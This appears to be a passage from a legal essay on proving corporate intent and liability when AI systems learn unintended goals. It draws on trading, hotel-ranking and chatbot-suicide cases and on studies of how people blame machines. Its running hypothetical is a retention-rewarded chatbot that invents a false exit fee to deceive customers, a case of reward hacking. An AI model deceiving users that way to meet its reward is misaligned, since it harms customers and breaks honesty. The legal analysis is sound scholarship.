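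It is less clear how to treat a rule that the chatbot learned. Bant's inferences depend on a system working "according to its terms", and a trained chatbot could have two sets of terms. Keeping a customer by citing a false fee is a success under its reward but an error under its instruction to be accurate. Bant would give more weight to what a company does in practice than to its formal policies. This favours the reward, since the company trained the chatbot on it and, as far as anyone can tell, never enforced the instruction.

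The presumption about knowledge helps an enforcer less. Most wavering customers in the example stay even after an accurate answer, so the chatbot does not need the false fee to work, and the company could honestly believe that its chatbot was truthful and fairly effective. A sudden rise in the number of customers who stay would be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove that anyone had found the cause.

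An older Australian case that Bant discusses is closer to the chatbot case than Productivity Partners is. A training company called Empower paid recruiters a commission for each enrolment and gave them almost no training, and none in consumer law. The Federal Court found that this system showed "callous indifference" to consumer protection, even though the regulator did not allege that any particular officer knew of specific misconduct by a recruiter. Rewarding a chatbot for each customer who stays, and never checking its statements, is similar. But Empower also paid for some of the laptops and gift vouchers that recruiters used to attract students, so it played a more active part in the misconduct than the telecoms company did in inventing the fee.

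Systems intentionality can therefore cover some goals that no human held. If the chatbot deceives customers to keep them, the deception serves the purpose the company built it for, and a court could treat it as the company's chosen means. The argument is much weaker in the variant where the company has fixed the reward but the chatbot still cites an exit fee after the company launches a tariff without one. Both the reward and the instruction then favour accuracy, so the company has a good chance of proving a genuine mistake, unless it leaves the error uncorrected.

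### Before and after the company finds out

Suppose the chatbot starts inventing fees in March and nobody notices. In June an engineer finds the false statements in the logs and writes to the manager in charge of customer retention. The manager leaves the reward unchanged because cancellations have fallen, and nobody tells the board. The table shows how a case that depends on dishonest intent would probably turn out under each rule.

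| Rule | March to June | After the manager decides to do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's intent (US federal law) | Fails, because no employee knew of the lie | Probably succeeds, because the manager knew, acted within the job and meant the company to benefit |
| Directing mind (traditional English rule) | Fails | Fails, unless the board had given the manager full control of that part of the business |
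| Senior manager (UK, since 2023) | Fails | Succeeds if the manager is senior enough and commits the fraud |
| Combined knowledge (some US courts) | May prove knowledge, but not intent | Adds little, because the manager already knew |
| Corporate culture (Australian Criminal Code) | Possible, if the company's practices led to false claims | Stronger, because the company has tolerated them |
| Systems intentionality | Arguable from the reward and the lack of checks | Strong, because the company has kept a means it knows to be false |

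Under every rule that requires a guilty individual, the engineer's message matters far more than the chatbot's learned goal. Once the manager has read it, a person is letting a profitable lie continue through the chatbot. Evidence of a learned goal can still help the prosecutor. If tests had shown the manager that the chatbot would find some way to frighten customers as long as the reward stayed the same, the manager could hardly claim to have thought the problem would go away.

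The outcome would be different if the manager had switched the chatbot off the next day. Bant treats a prompt correction as evidence that the original result was a mistake. A slow response could count against the company even if nobody decided to keep the lie. In another case Bant describes, a college received many complaints about its recruiters, including reports that reached its chief executive, and made no significant changes. The Federal Court considered this when it found the college's enrolment system unconscionable.

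The manager might also reply, "Please don't send me any more of these logs." That is unlikely to help, because under the American doctrine of wilful blindness, a person who is aware of a high probability that something is true and deliberately avoids confirming it can count as knowing it. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, would apply this doctrine to companies that refuse to test an opaque system even though tests are available. Their argument is sound if the company has had some warning. Without a warning, failing to test looks more like negligence, because a person has to suspect something before they can deliberately avoid confirming it.

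The manager may be personally liable too. In Productivity Partners, the Court held that Blake Wills, for a time the college's acting chief executive, was knowingly concerned in its contravention. To be liable, Wills had to know the facts that made the conduct unconscionable but, as Sparke Helmore explains, not that it was unconscionable. The college's parent company was also liable because the Court attributed Wills's knowledge and conduct to it.

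### Proposals for the period when nobody knew

Between March and June, the telecoms company is better off than if a human sales agent had knowingly told the same lie. Ayres and Balkin (2024) object to this kind of result in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, arguing that people generally should not owe a lower duty of care because they use an AI agent instead of a human one.

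Ayres and Balkin propose two changes. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. And where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and use an AI program would have to act reasonably. Ayres and Balkin argue that subjective tests, which depend on a person's actual state of mind, exist mainly to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the US Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for making threats had some awareness that the statements were threatening, partly so that fear of prosecution would not silence lawful speakers. An AI program has no such freedom to protect, and fear of prosecution cannot silence it.

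But programs are not the defendants, and an engineer who faces a fraud conviction for carelessness has the same interest in liberty as anyone else. Treating careless engineers as fraudsters could also deter useful work. The proposal makes more sense for damages and regulatory penalties. Ayres and Balkin's own examples are defamation and copyright. If a language model falsely accuses someone of a crime, they would compare its developer to the maker of a defectively designed product and ask whether the developer took reasonable care with training data, filters, testing and updates.

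Their presumption about intention also goes well beyond the authority they cite. The passage they quote from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, treats a result as intended if the actor knows it is certain or substantially certain to follow. Many foreseeable results are far from certain, such as a chatbot misleading some customers because it is rewarded for keeping them.

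Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of the view that AI systems cannot have intentions because they lack minds. They think this underestimates how often the law already constructs intent or imputes it. In their view, legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, so a court can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for one legal purpose and not for another. They offer five factors, here applied to the chatbot:

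- **Autonomy and initiative:** how far the system goes beyond its instructions. Nobody suggested a fee to the chatbot.
- **Goal persistence:** whether it adapts to obstacles while pursuing the same result. The chatbot might try another deterrent when a customer knows that there is no fee.
- **Inducement of reliance:** whether its design leads people to trust it. The chatbot speaks for the company about the customer's own contract.
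- **Opacity:** whether anyone can explain what it did. If the company can't, a court might draw an inference against it or require less proof.
- **Deployment context:** whether the setting is sensitive or the users are vulnerable. This would matter most if many of the customers were in debt.

Gervais and Nay disagree with Ayres and Balkin less than it seems. Both pairs would attribute intentions to AI programs where necessary, and both keep liability with the people and companies involved. Gervais and Nay reject legal personhood for AI, and in criminal law they would punish reckless decisions to deploy a system rather than attribute guilt to the system itself.

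Goal persistence is the most useful of the five factors for finding out whether the chatbot has a goal. Gervais and Nay support it with their own experiments on AI agents. Opacity and deployment context are reasons to make a claimant's task easier, but they don't indicate that the system was pursuing a goal. A badly documented hospital chatbot that made random errors could score highly on both. The factors also have no fixed weights, so two courts could reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot.

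Mukherjee and Chang want courts to use a system's technical features as evidence about the people behind it. They match three kinds of evidence to three elements of legal fault:

| Evidence | What it would help to prove | In the chatbot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function, other coded objectives and fine-tuning data | Intent | One point for each customer who stays |
| The system's predictions, risk scores and warnings | Foreseeability | Any logged warning that a reply about fees may be false |
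| Safeguards and design choices | Whether the company took reasonable care | No check of the chatbot's statements against the price list |

In their view, a reward designed to get around copyright protections would be direct evidence of a specific intent to infringe. A broad aim such as "maximize user engagement at all costs" might indicate recklessness or negligence if it foreseeably led to harmful content. The telecoms company's reward is closer to the broad aim, because keeping customers is lawful and the reward doesn't specify how to do it.

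### Which proposal copes with an unintended goal?

Mukherjee and Chang describe an AI system's goal-directedness as the "encoded, operational will of its human creators". This description fits the decision to reward retention, but it fits the invented fee poorly, because the company neither encoded nor wanted that fee. Their method of proving intent works for the training objective, but an enforcer who used it to prove a learned goal would be assuming that the learned goal matched the training objective.

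Training data can mislead an enforcer in the same way. Mukherjee and Chang count goals implicit in a fine-tuning dataset as evidence of intent. But in the variant with the repaired reward, all the company's contracts happened to include a fee at the time of training, and nobody selected the data to teach the chatbot to mislead later customers. The case would be different if the company had deliberately picked transcripts from sales staff it knew were bluffing.

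Mukherjee and Chang are also too generous to claimants in one respect when they discuss foreseeability. They suggest that a developer might be deemed to know of risks reflected in its training data. Large language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, including descriptions of most known kinds of fraud, so a developer would be deemed to know of nearly every risk. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that courts would have to work out the limits. A specific warning in the chatbot's logs would be much better evidence, especially if someone was responsible for reading them.

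The part of their framework that deals with care is more convincing. They use a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a precaution is required if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose that the telecoms company could have compared a regular sample of the chatbot's statements with its price list for €5,000, and that the false fee cost customers €225,000, as in the earlier example. The check was worth making if

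P > 5,000 / 225,000 ≈ 2.2%.

Given what developers now know about reward hacking, a reasonable company would surely have put the risk above 2%. The calculation doesn't require anyone to decide whether the chatbot had a goal. It also works for the new-tariff variant, since a company that changes its prices can easily foresee that its chatbot may keep quoting the old ones. Ayres and Balkin's reasonableness standard would lead to much the same result.

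Gervais and Nay's approach could reach further in a civil case. If the chatbot persistently steered customers away from leaving, a court might treat its false statements as intentional and hold the company responsible, much as an employer is responsible for an employee's wrongs. Mukherjee and Chang doubt that agency law can support this. A legal agent has to consent to act for someone else, which an AI system cannot do, and they think that autonomy weakens the control on which an employer's liability depends. Gervais and Nay answer that a principal who delegates more discretion normally bears more of the risk. Their argument about autonomy is stronger, since human employees also act in ways their employers don't expect. But outside contract law, where American statutes already recognise "electronic agents", a court would have to extend the existing rules.

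Courts probably should not call the chatbot's conduct intentional. A finding of intention can lead to heavier penalties as well as liability, including larger fines under the AI Act. If the chatbot's learned goal counted as the company's intention, a company that failed to check its chatbot could be treated like one that trained it to lie. Negligence describes the failure to check more accurately, and customers would still have a claim where the law allows one for careless misstatements.

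A negligence claim would not help customers if the chatbot had learned something no reasonable test would have revealed. Gervais and Nay accept that fault-based liability will often be insufficient for opaque systems used on a large scale. They suggest compulsory insurance, pooled compensation funds or making businesses bear the cost of harm from their activities. Under schemes like these, customers could get their money back without proving what any person, company or chatbot intended.

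## How courts and lay people read a purpose into software

A compensation fund does not help a prosecutor who has to prove dishonest intent. Courts have already had to determine what software was for, or what it did in practice, in cases about trading programs and a hotel search site. People designed that software's rules, so only some of the courts' methods will work on the cancellation chatbot.

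### A program built to cancel its own orders

In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, upheld a trader's convictions for commodities fraud and "spoofing". Spoofing means placing an order to buy or sell with the intent to cancel it before anyone trades on it. Coscia had commissioned two programs that traded futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price) for about ten weeks in 2011. One round of trading in copper went like this:

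1. The software offered to sell five contracts at 32755, slightly above the market price.
2. It placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. Demand seemed to be rising, and the five contracts sold at 32755.
3. It then did the reverse, bidding for five contracts at 32750 while placing sell orders for 184 contracts at 32770 and 32765. Supply now seemed plentiful.
4. It bought its five contracts at 32750 and cancelled the large orders.

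The round took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia's software repeated the pattern tens of thousands of times and earned him $1.4 million.

Coscia argued that the large orders were real, since anyone could have traded on them while they were open. He also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so a high cancellation rate proves little. The prosecutors' better evidence was the difference between his large and small orders. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of the small orders but only 0.08% of the large ones. A compliance director from another exchange testified that traders normally use one order size, with one cancellation rate. Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders.

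The software's design supported the same conclusion. It cancelled a large order after a set time, usually milliseconds, as soon as anyone filled part of it, or once the small order had gone through. Together, these rules left a large order almost no chance of being filled, though a cautious trader might want any one of them, and Coscia said at trial that they reduced his risk. The court contrasted this with a stop-loss order, which a trader wants to carry out if the price reaches a certain level.

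The programmer, Jeremiah Park, also testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Regulators had earlier asked Coscia why only the large orders had these protections, and he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." The Seventh Circuit accepted that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but held that a rational jury could easily find intent from the evidence as a whole.

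The judges wrote of the "objective of the computer program", but they needed evidence of Coscia's intent, and the code provided it in much the same way as a letter of instruction would. If a firm instead trained a trading system with a reward for profit, and the system learned by itself to place and cancel large orders, its fill rates could look just like Coscia's. A prosecutor could use them to prove what the system does, but there would be no cancellation rules to read and no programmer who remembered asking what the orders were for. Until somebody at the firm noticed the pattern and let it continue, it would be hard to prove that any person intended to cancel the orders.

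### What the programmer knew

The Singapore case concerned a contract rather than a crime. In April 2017 Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, changed some passwords and forgot to update one of its own programs to match. That program supplied most of the buy and sell orders on the exchange, and without it there were far fewer. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That was an offer from a trading firm, B2C2, to sell ether for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

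Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written its software almost alone. The software calculated its prices from those on the exchange and would have stopped if there were no usable orders, so Boonen gave it a fallback "deep price" of 10 bitcoin. Quoine argued that he did this to profit from other people's errors. Singapore law can release a party from a contract it made by mistake if the other side knew of the mistake, but neither side knew these trades were happening.

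In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew. The trial judge had considered his state of mind when he wrote the relevant part of the program. The majority also considered knowledge gained up to the moment of the contract, including by anyone running the program, since a person might discover a mistake later and leave the program on to profit from it. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the price he set, and whether he set it to take advantage of such a mistake.

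The majority concluded that he had not. The trial judge had found that Boonen's overriding reason was to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, and that he thought trades at the deep price were unlikely. The morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". The email came too late to show what he knew beforehand, but the majority thought it read like the reaction of someone who had not planned for this. B2C2 won its contract claim. The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades, and that alone was nearly enough to defeat Quoine's main argument.

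Judge Jonathan Mance, dissenting, objected that the majority's approach left out the state of the market at the time of the trades, which a court would normally treat as central. Under that approach, because no programmer could foresee a particular failure, a party like Quoine would have to prove that every possible trade at the deep price would be a mistake. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and would have let Quoine undo the trades. The majority replied that this test was artificial because both sides had chosen a way of trading in which nobody would check the terms before a trade went through.

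For a trained system, Mance's test is easier to apply, because it doesn't require a programmer to have planned the system's behavior. Anyone at the telecoms company who saw a transcript with the invented fee would know at once that something had gone wrong. That is a reasonable basis for undoing a bargain or refunding a customer. But it would not show that anyone intended to mislead the customer, so it would not help in a fraud case.

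### Why "deterministic" is the wrong dividing line

The Singapore Court of Appeal limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on how the Singapore rules on mistake might apply to AI, also divides AI systems into deterministic and non-deterministic.

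The purpose of a deterministic program isn't always easier to establish than that of a non-deterministic one. A company can set a trained chatbot to choose its most probable reply every time, which makes it more or less deterministic, although nobody wrote the rules behind its replies. A programmer can also write a short program that picks one of two prices at random. That program is not deterministic, but the programmer knows exactly what it might do and why.

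The court's reasoning actually depends on B2C2's software doing only what Boonen had programmed it to do. A judge could therefore start with the strange price and work back to the person who chose it. With the cancellation chatbot, a judge who starts with the false fee will find an engineer who chose a reward, perhaps another firm that built the underlying language model, and thousands of customers whose reactions shaped the replies, but no one who chose the fee. The engineer's knowledge is still relevant, but mainly to whether the company should have expected something like this.

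The court's longer period does suit trained systems, because it would cover what the telecoms manager knew after reading the engineer's message.

### What Trivago's ranking favoured

In the hotel case, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the consumer regulator, sued Trivago, which runs a website that compares hotel prices from many booking sites. The case began with Trivago's Australian television advertisements, which promised to help people find "the ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, the website displayed one offer in large green type. Booking sites paid Trivago for each click on their offers, and they bid how much they would pay.

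In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V.* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia found that Trivago's website implied that the offer shown in green was either the cheapest or better in some other way. To find out whether this was true, the court heard two computer scientists, one called by each side, who had descriptions of the algorithm and data from four cities on three dates. The algorithm scored each offer on about a dozen inputs, including the room price and the payment per click, and showed the highest-scoring offer in green.

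The experts agreed that the winning offer was not the cheapest in 66.8% of listings. It was within 1% of the lowest price in 63.1% of listings, but more than 10% above it in about one in nine. When the winning offer was not the cheapest, its booking site had bid more per click than the cheapest offer's site in 95.9% of cases.

The two experts disagreed about which input mattered most because they used different methods. The ACCC's expert, Bajanov, trained a statistical model to predict which offers had won and measured how much each input contributed to the predictions. Trivago's expert, Parkes, changed the inputs in various ways and recorded how the winner changed. The ranges below cover the three dates.

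| Input | Importance in predicting actual winners (Bajanov) | Importance when inputs are changed (Parkes) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per click | 52.9–59.2% | 33.8–44.8% |
| Room price | 0.7–1.0% | 45.5–60.0% |
| Trivago's adjustment to the payment | 8.7–18.3% | 4.0–13.3% |

A hypothetical example shows how both sets of figures can be right. Suppose the algorithm treats each dollar of payment as a $2 cut in the room price. Site A charges $200 and pays $1, site B charges $201 and pays $2, and site C charges $230 and pays $3. The adjusted prices are $198, $197 and $224, so B wins. B beats A only because of its payment, but C's larger payment can't make up for its high price. If most serious offers resemble A and B, the payment will predict nearly every winner, but B would still lose the top position if its price rose by $10.

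Justice Moshinsky found both methods useful for answering different questions, so he did not choose between them. Even on Parkes's figures, the payment was the second most important input. The court held that Trivago had misled consumers. Trivago appealed and lost in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), as the regulator announced in *trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads*.

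### Explanations that Trivago could not prove

Trivago's algorithm did not consider features such as free breakfast or free cancellation, but Parkes suggested in Trivago's defence that booking sites' payments might reflect them indirectly. A site with a better offer would expect more of its visitors to book, so it could afford to pay more per click. In three small samples, of 27, 28 and 30 listings, Parkes found that the significant differences in features favoured the green offer. The judge declined to infer that the payments reflected these features, because neither expert could see how booking sites decided what to bid, and Parkes had not estimated what the extra features were worth.

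The telecoms company would probably argue, similarly, that it rewarded the chatbot for keeping customers because satisfied customers stay, which made retention a stand-in for good service. A court that followed the Trivago judgment would want evidence that retention and good service went together in practice. The company's own records suggest that they did not, since customers stayed more often after being quoted a false fee.

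Trivago had also told the regulator that one input measured the quality of a booking site's web page. It called none of its staff to explain how it calculated the input, and the judge refused to accept the description. SCL's *The Deceptive Algorithm in Court*, a commentary for technology lawyers, warns that a short description of an algorithm won't settle such disputes. An enforcer should be equally careful with a provider's account of what its training rewards.

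Even thorough expert evidence could not establish what Trivago's managers had wanted. In its later judgment on penalties, the Federal Court of Australia found that Trivago had designed the algorithm intentionally, "in the sense of not accidental", and that the breaches were a product of its business model. The court did not determine the company's state of mind, and doubted there was enough evidence to do so. It still imposed penalties totalling A$44.7 million, and estimated that consumers had overpaid by about A$30 million, according to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*.

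### Using the Trivago method on a trained system

The Trivago experts' method carries over to trained systems better than the other two because it compares inputs with outputs. Bajanov didn't at first have the weights that Trivago's algorithm gave to its inputs, so he reconstructed them from the data. When the experts later compared his version with the real weights, price had the largest influence on an offer's score in both versions on two of the dates. An investigator can study a trained system the same way, without having to find a readable rule inside it or a programmer who wrote one.

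Both experts' methods would be useful for the chatbot, and using only one could mislead. Suppose that nearly every customer in the conversation logs is on a tariff with no exit fee. A model built on those logs would show that the tariff has almost no influence on whether the chatbot mentions a fee, because the tariff hardly ever varies. The investigator could then run test conversations that are identical except for the tariff. If the chatbot cites a fee just as often whether or not one exists, the truth evidently has little influence on its replies. If it cites a fee far more often when the customer wants to leave, the customer's wish to leave evidently influences its replies.

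This will be harder than it was with Trivago, whose algorithm had a short list of inputs, nearly all of them numbers. A customer can type anything to a chatbot, so the investigator has to guess which features of a conversation matter and could miss the one that does. A chatbot that is still being trained may also have changed since the customers complained, so the telecoms company would need to have kept the earlier version.

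What a system favours may also differ from its goal. The Federal Court only had to compare Trivago's advertising with the offers the site ranked first. It did not have to ask whether the algorithm would have found another way to raise revenue if booking sites had stopped bidding. The algorithm almost certainly would not have, because it could only calculate scores. A chatbot can vary its methods, and evidence that it does so would go beyond what the court needed in Trivago.

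### Do ordinary people think that AI can mean to do harm?

A jury decided what Coscia intended, and a jury might one day hear a case about a chatbot. Most philosophers think it makes no sense to blame a machine, but many other people seem willing to.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 people a short story in which an agent knowingly risks causing substantial harm. The agent was a human, a group or a robot controlled by AI, and the harm either happened or did not. Participants judged whether the action was wrong, how much blame the agent deserved, and whether it had been reckless or had wanted to cause harm. Their answers were relatively similar for all three agents.

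"Relatively similar" could still mean modestly different. The study used six versions of the story, so if each participant read one and the groups were equal, about 85 people read each version. A comparison between groups of that size can easily miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

Stuart and Kneer tested whether people who say a robot "knew" about a risk are only speaking loosely, as when someone says that a car doesn't want to start. They let participants say that the robot had states such as knowledge only in a metaphorical sense, but most were evidently unwilling to downgrade their answers. This suggests that a lawyer should not assume jurors will treat words like "knew" as a figure of speech, though it doesn't show that the participants had a considered view about machine minds.

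Unexpectedly, participants blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people sense a danger of excusing the responsible humans. That may be right, but testing it directly would require varying whether the story includes a person or company that could take the blame, and asking participants how much blame that person or company deserves.

### When people blame the machine more, and when less

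Stuart and Kneer review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Malle and colleagues found that roughly 60–70% of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents for breaking moral norms. In a study by Hong and Williams, participants blamed an AI as much as a human for a parole decision based on racist assumptions. The result closest to the cancellation chatbot comes from an experiment by Kneer, in which people were as willing to say that a robot had lied and had intended to deceive as to say the same of a human.

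In other studies, people were less willing to blame an AI or to say that a machine has a mind. Shank, DeSanti and Maninger used stories based on real events, including one about an AI that posted hate speech. They varied whether the AI acted alone, worked under supervision or only advised a human, and participants typically thought the AI was less at fault than the human. When Banks asked people directly whether a particular robot had a mind, about 60% said no. A juror might therefore deny that the telecoms company's chatbot has a mind and still say that it lied.

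Details that lawyers are likely to mention can also change the answers. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart (2021) used a story about an AI system that risks poisoning people with a new fertiliser. The more sophisticated the AI seemed, the more participants attributed mental states to it and blamed it. Shank and DeSanti found that including information about the AI's algorithm raised ratings of both mental states and blame. An expert who explains the chatbot's training in detail, hoping to show that it is only a statistical system, might therefore make some jurors more inclined to think it meant to deceive.

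This could help either side. A prosecutor might hope that jurors who see the chatbot as deceitful will be angrier with the company that ran it. The company might prefer them to conclude that the chatbot acted on its own and that its managers were victims too. A judge could tell the jury that the chatbot's supposed intention does not normally count as the company's, but the experiments above don't test whether jurors would follow that instruction.

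### From a questionnaire to a jury

Short stories of this kind leave out most of what makes a trial difficult. Stuart and Kneer's participants were told that the agent knowingly ran a risk, but a prosecutor would have to prove that knowledge with disputed evidence. The jurors in Coscia's case sat through a seven-day trial, with testimony from the programmer and other traders, cross-examination and competing statistics. Jurors also receive legal instructions, have to reach a verdict together, and know that it may send a person to prison. A rating someone gives alone after reading a story is therefore a poor guide to what a jury would decide.

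The experiments also mostly test how people judge the machine, but the defendants would be the telecoms company and its managers. Blame for a machine could add to blame for the company or replace some of it. A jury may never hear the case. Judges decided the Quoine and Trivago cases without one, and under the AI Act a regulator usually makes the first decision.

A mock trial would be more informative. Several groups of jurors could hear the same evidence about the telecoms company, including the engineer's message and the manager's failure to act. The expert would tell some groups that the chatbot "learned to deceive customers" and others that "training made false statements about fees more frequent". If the groups reached different verdicts on the manager, the courts would have good reason to control how witnesses describe such systems.

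## Product liability and what a product is for

A person injured by a defective product can often win damages without proving that anyone meant to do harm. Sometimes the manufacturer is liable no matter how careful it was, a rule called strict liability. Product liability could therefore apply to a system with an unintended goal even while nobody at the company knew about it. The maker's intentions still matter under one American test, which compares a product with its "intended design", and AI developers now publish long documents on how they intend their models to behave.

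### The American tests

The best-known summary of American law on defective products is the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which the American Law Institute published in 1998. It recognises three kinds of defect. Each state decides how much of the Restatement to follow, because it is not a statute. Many states also use the previous Restatement's test, which is based on what consumers expect.

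| Test | A product is defective if | What the test depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | It departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care | The maker's plan for the product |
| Design defect | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and without that design it is not reasonably safe | Foreseeability |
| Inadequate warnings | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and without them it is not reasonably safe | Foreseeability |
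| Consumer expectations | It is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect | Expectations about intended or foreseeable use |

If a kettle's handle comes off because a factory worker left out a screw, the kettle has a manufacturing defect, however good the factory's inspections were. If every kettle in the range is made as designed but has a handle that gets too hot to hold, the buyer has to show that the maker could have foreseen the burns and could reasonably have used a safer handle.

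None of these tests requires proof that the maker wanted anyone to get hurt. "Intended" in the first test refers to what the product should be like, which a claimant would normally prove with drawings and specifications.

The two best-known American chatbot cases come from Florida and California, and both states depart from the Restatement. Florida's Supreme Court refused in 2015 to make claimants prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. In California, a claimant can rely on consumers' expectations or argue that a design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This rule could be very useful against an AI developer, which knows far more than the claimant about its design.

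### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A claimant first has to show that a chatbot is a product. The Restatement defines products mainly as tangible goods. American courts long treated software as information or a service, which usually ruled out strict liability (Gervais and Nay).

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered the question for Character A.I., an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities and others. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had become deeply attached to some of the characters, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed the technology.

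The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case at the outset. At that stage a judge takes the claimant's allegations as true and decides only whether they could support a claim. On 21 May 2025 the court let most of the case continue.

In deciding whether Character A.I. was a product, the court distinguished the app's design from the ideas expressed in it. Courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, so Garcia could not use product liability to attack what the characters said about sex or suicide. But Garcia also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms such as stuttering. The court held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects like these, because the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design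 defects".

If a chatbot has an unintended goal, a claimant would do better to challenge the training that produced thousands of similar replies than to challenge one reply. Under this distinction, a reward that makes false sentences more frequent looks like design, while a single false sentence looks like content. The claimant would need the training records to make this case.

The court also made several other rulings:

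- **Negligence:** by releasing the app, the defendants created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control, so they owed a duty of care.
- **Warnings:** Garcia could claim that the defendants had failed to warn of the app's dangers.
- **Google:** it could be liable as the maker of a component and for aiding and abetting. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge, and Garcia's allegations about Google's internal research on the dangers of its models were enough at this stage.
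- **Intentional infliction of emotional distress:** the court dismissed this claim because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough in law and was not directed at Garcia.
- **Free speech:** the court was "not prepared" to hold at this stage that the chatbot's output was speech that the US Constitution protects.

In the free-speech ruling, the court drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when an AI tool decides what is "hateful". A developer that wants constitutional protection therefore has a reason to argue that its chatbot's words reflect human choices, but to escape blame for an unintended goal, it would prefer to argue that no human chose the words. It might avoid the contradiction by relying on its users' right to receive speech, which the court allowed the defendants to assert.

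The order also quotes the older federal definition of AI, which refers to "human-defined objectives", but only in a footnote. The decision did not depend on whether a human had defined the chatbot's objectives.

The case ended without a trial. The court dismissed it after the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and gave them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The app's developer and Google had agreed "in principle" to settle several such suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

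So no court decided whether Character A.I. was defective. Gervais and Nay sometimes describe Garcia's allegations as findings, for example that the app's humanlike features foreseeably made young users dependent on it. The court held only that the allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the order as confirmation that courts are extending an approach from social media cases to AI systems. Goldman is more sceptical, and suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give claimants "false hope". Some caution is sensible, since this was one trial court's preliminary order. But the order's distinction between content and design gives other courts a workable way to hear such cases without treating every sentence a chatbot produces as a product.

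### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their claims include defective design, inadequate warnings and negligence, but not a manufacturing defect. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC argue that the death was the predictable result of "deliberate design choices".

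Much of their evidence of those choices comes from the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. The lawyers describe three stages:

1. From 2022, OpenAI's guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content about self-harm.
2. In May 2024, days before OpenAI released the model GPT-4o, the first Model Spec told it to let distressed users feel heard, to encourage them to seek support, and not to "change or quit the conversation".
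3. In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm out of its list of disallowed content and put it in a section on taking extra care. The new version also told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm.

The family's lawyers argue that the design fails both of California's tests. They say an ordinary consumer would not expect a chatbot to become a teenager's confidant and then give detailed instructions for suicide. They also say a safer alternative was available, because OpenAI had previously used a refusal rule and still refused some requests involving copyrighted material. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations.

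They also criticise the tests, saying that GPT-4o scored 100% in one self-harm category when testers used single prompts, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in longer conversations. If so, the first test did not match the way people use the product. An enforcer looking for an unintended goal should check for this mismatch, since a harmful pattern may appear only after many messages.

OpenAI described the problem as closer to an unintended failure. On the day the family sued, it published a post explaining that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" in long conversations. The family's lawyers use the post to show that OpenAI knew of a danger, but they also call this explanation "a distraction" from its decision to remove the refusal rule. They understandably prefer to focus on that decision, because if ChatGPT followed a written rule, they can prove the design by quoting it. If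 ChatGPT instead drifted away from its rules, they have to show what it had learned to do and that OpenAI could have foreseen it.

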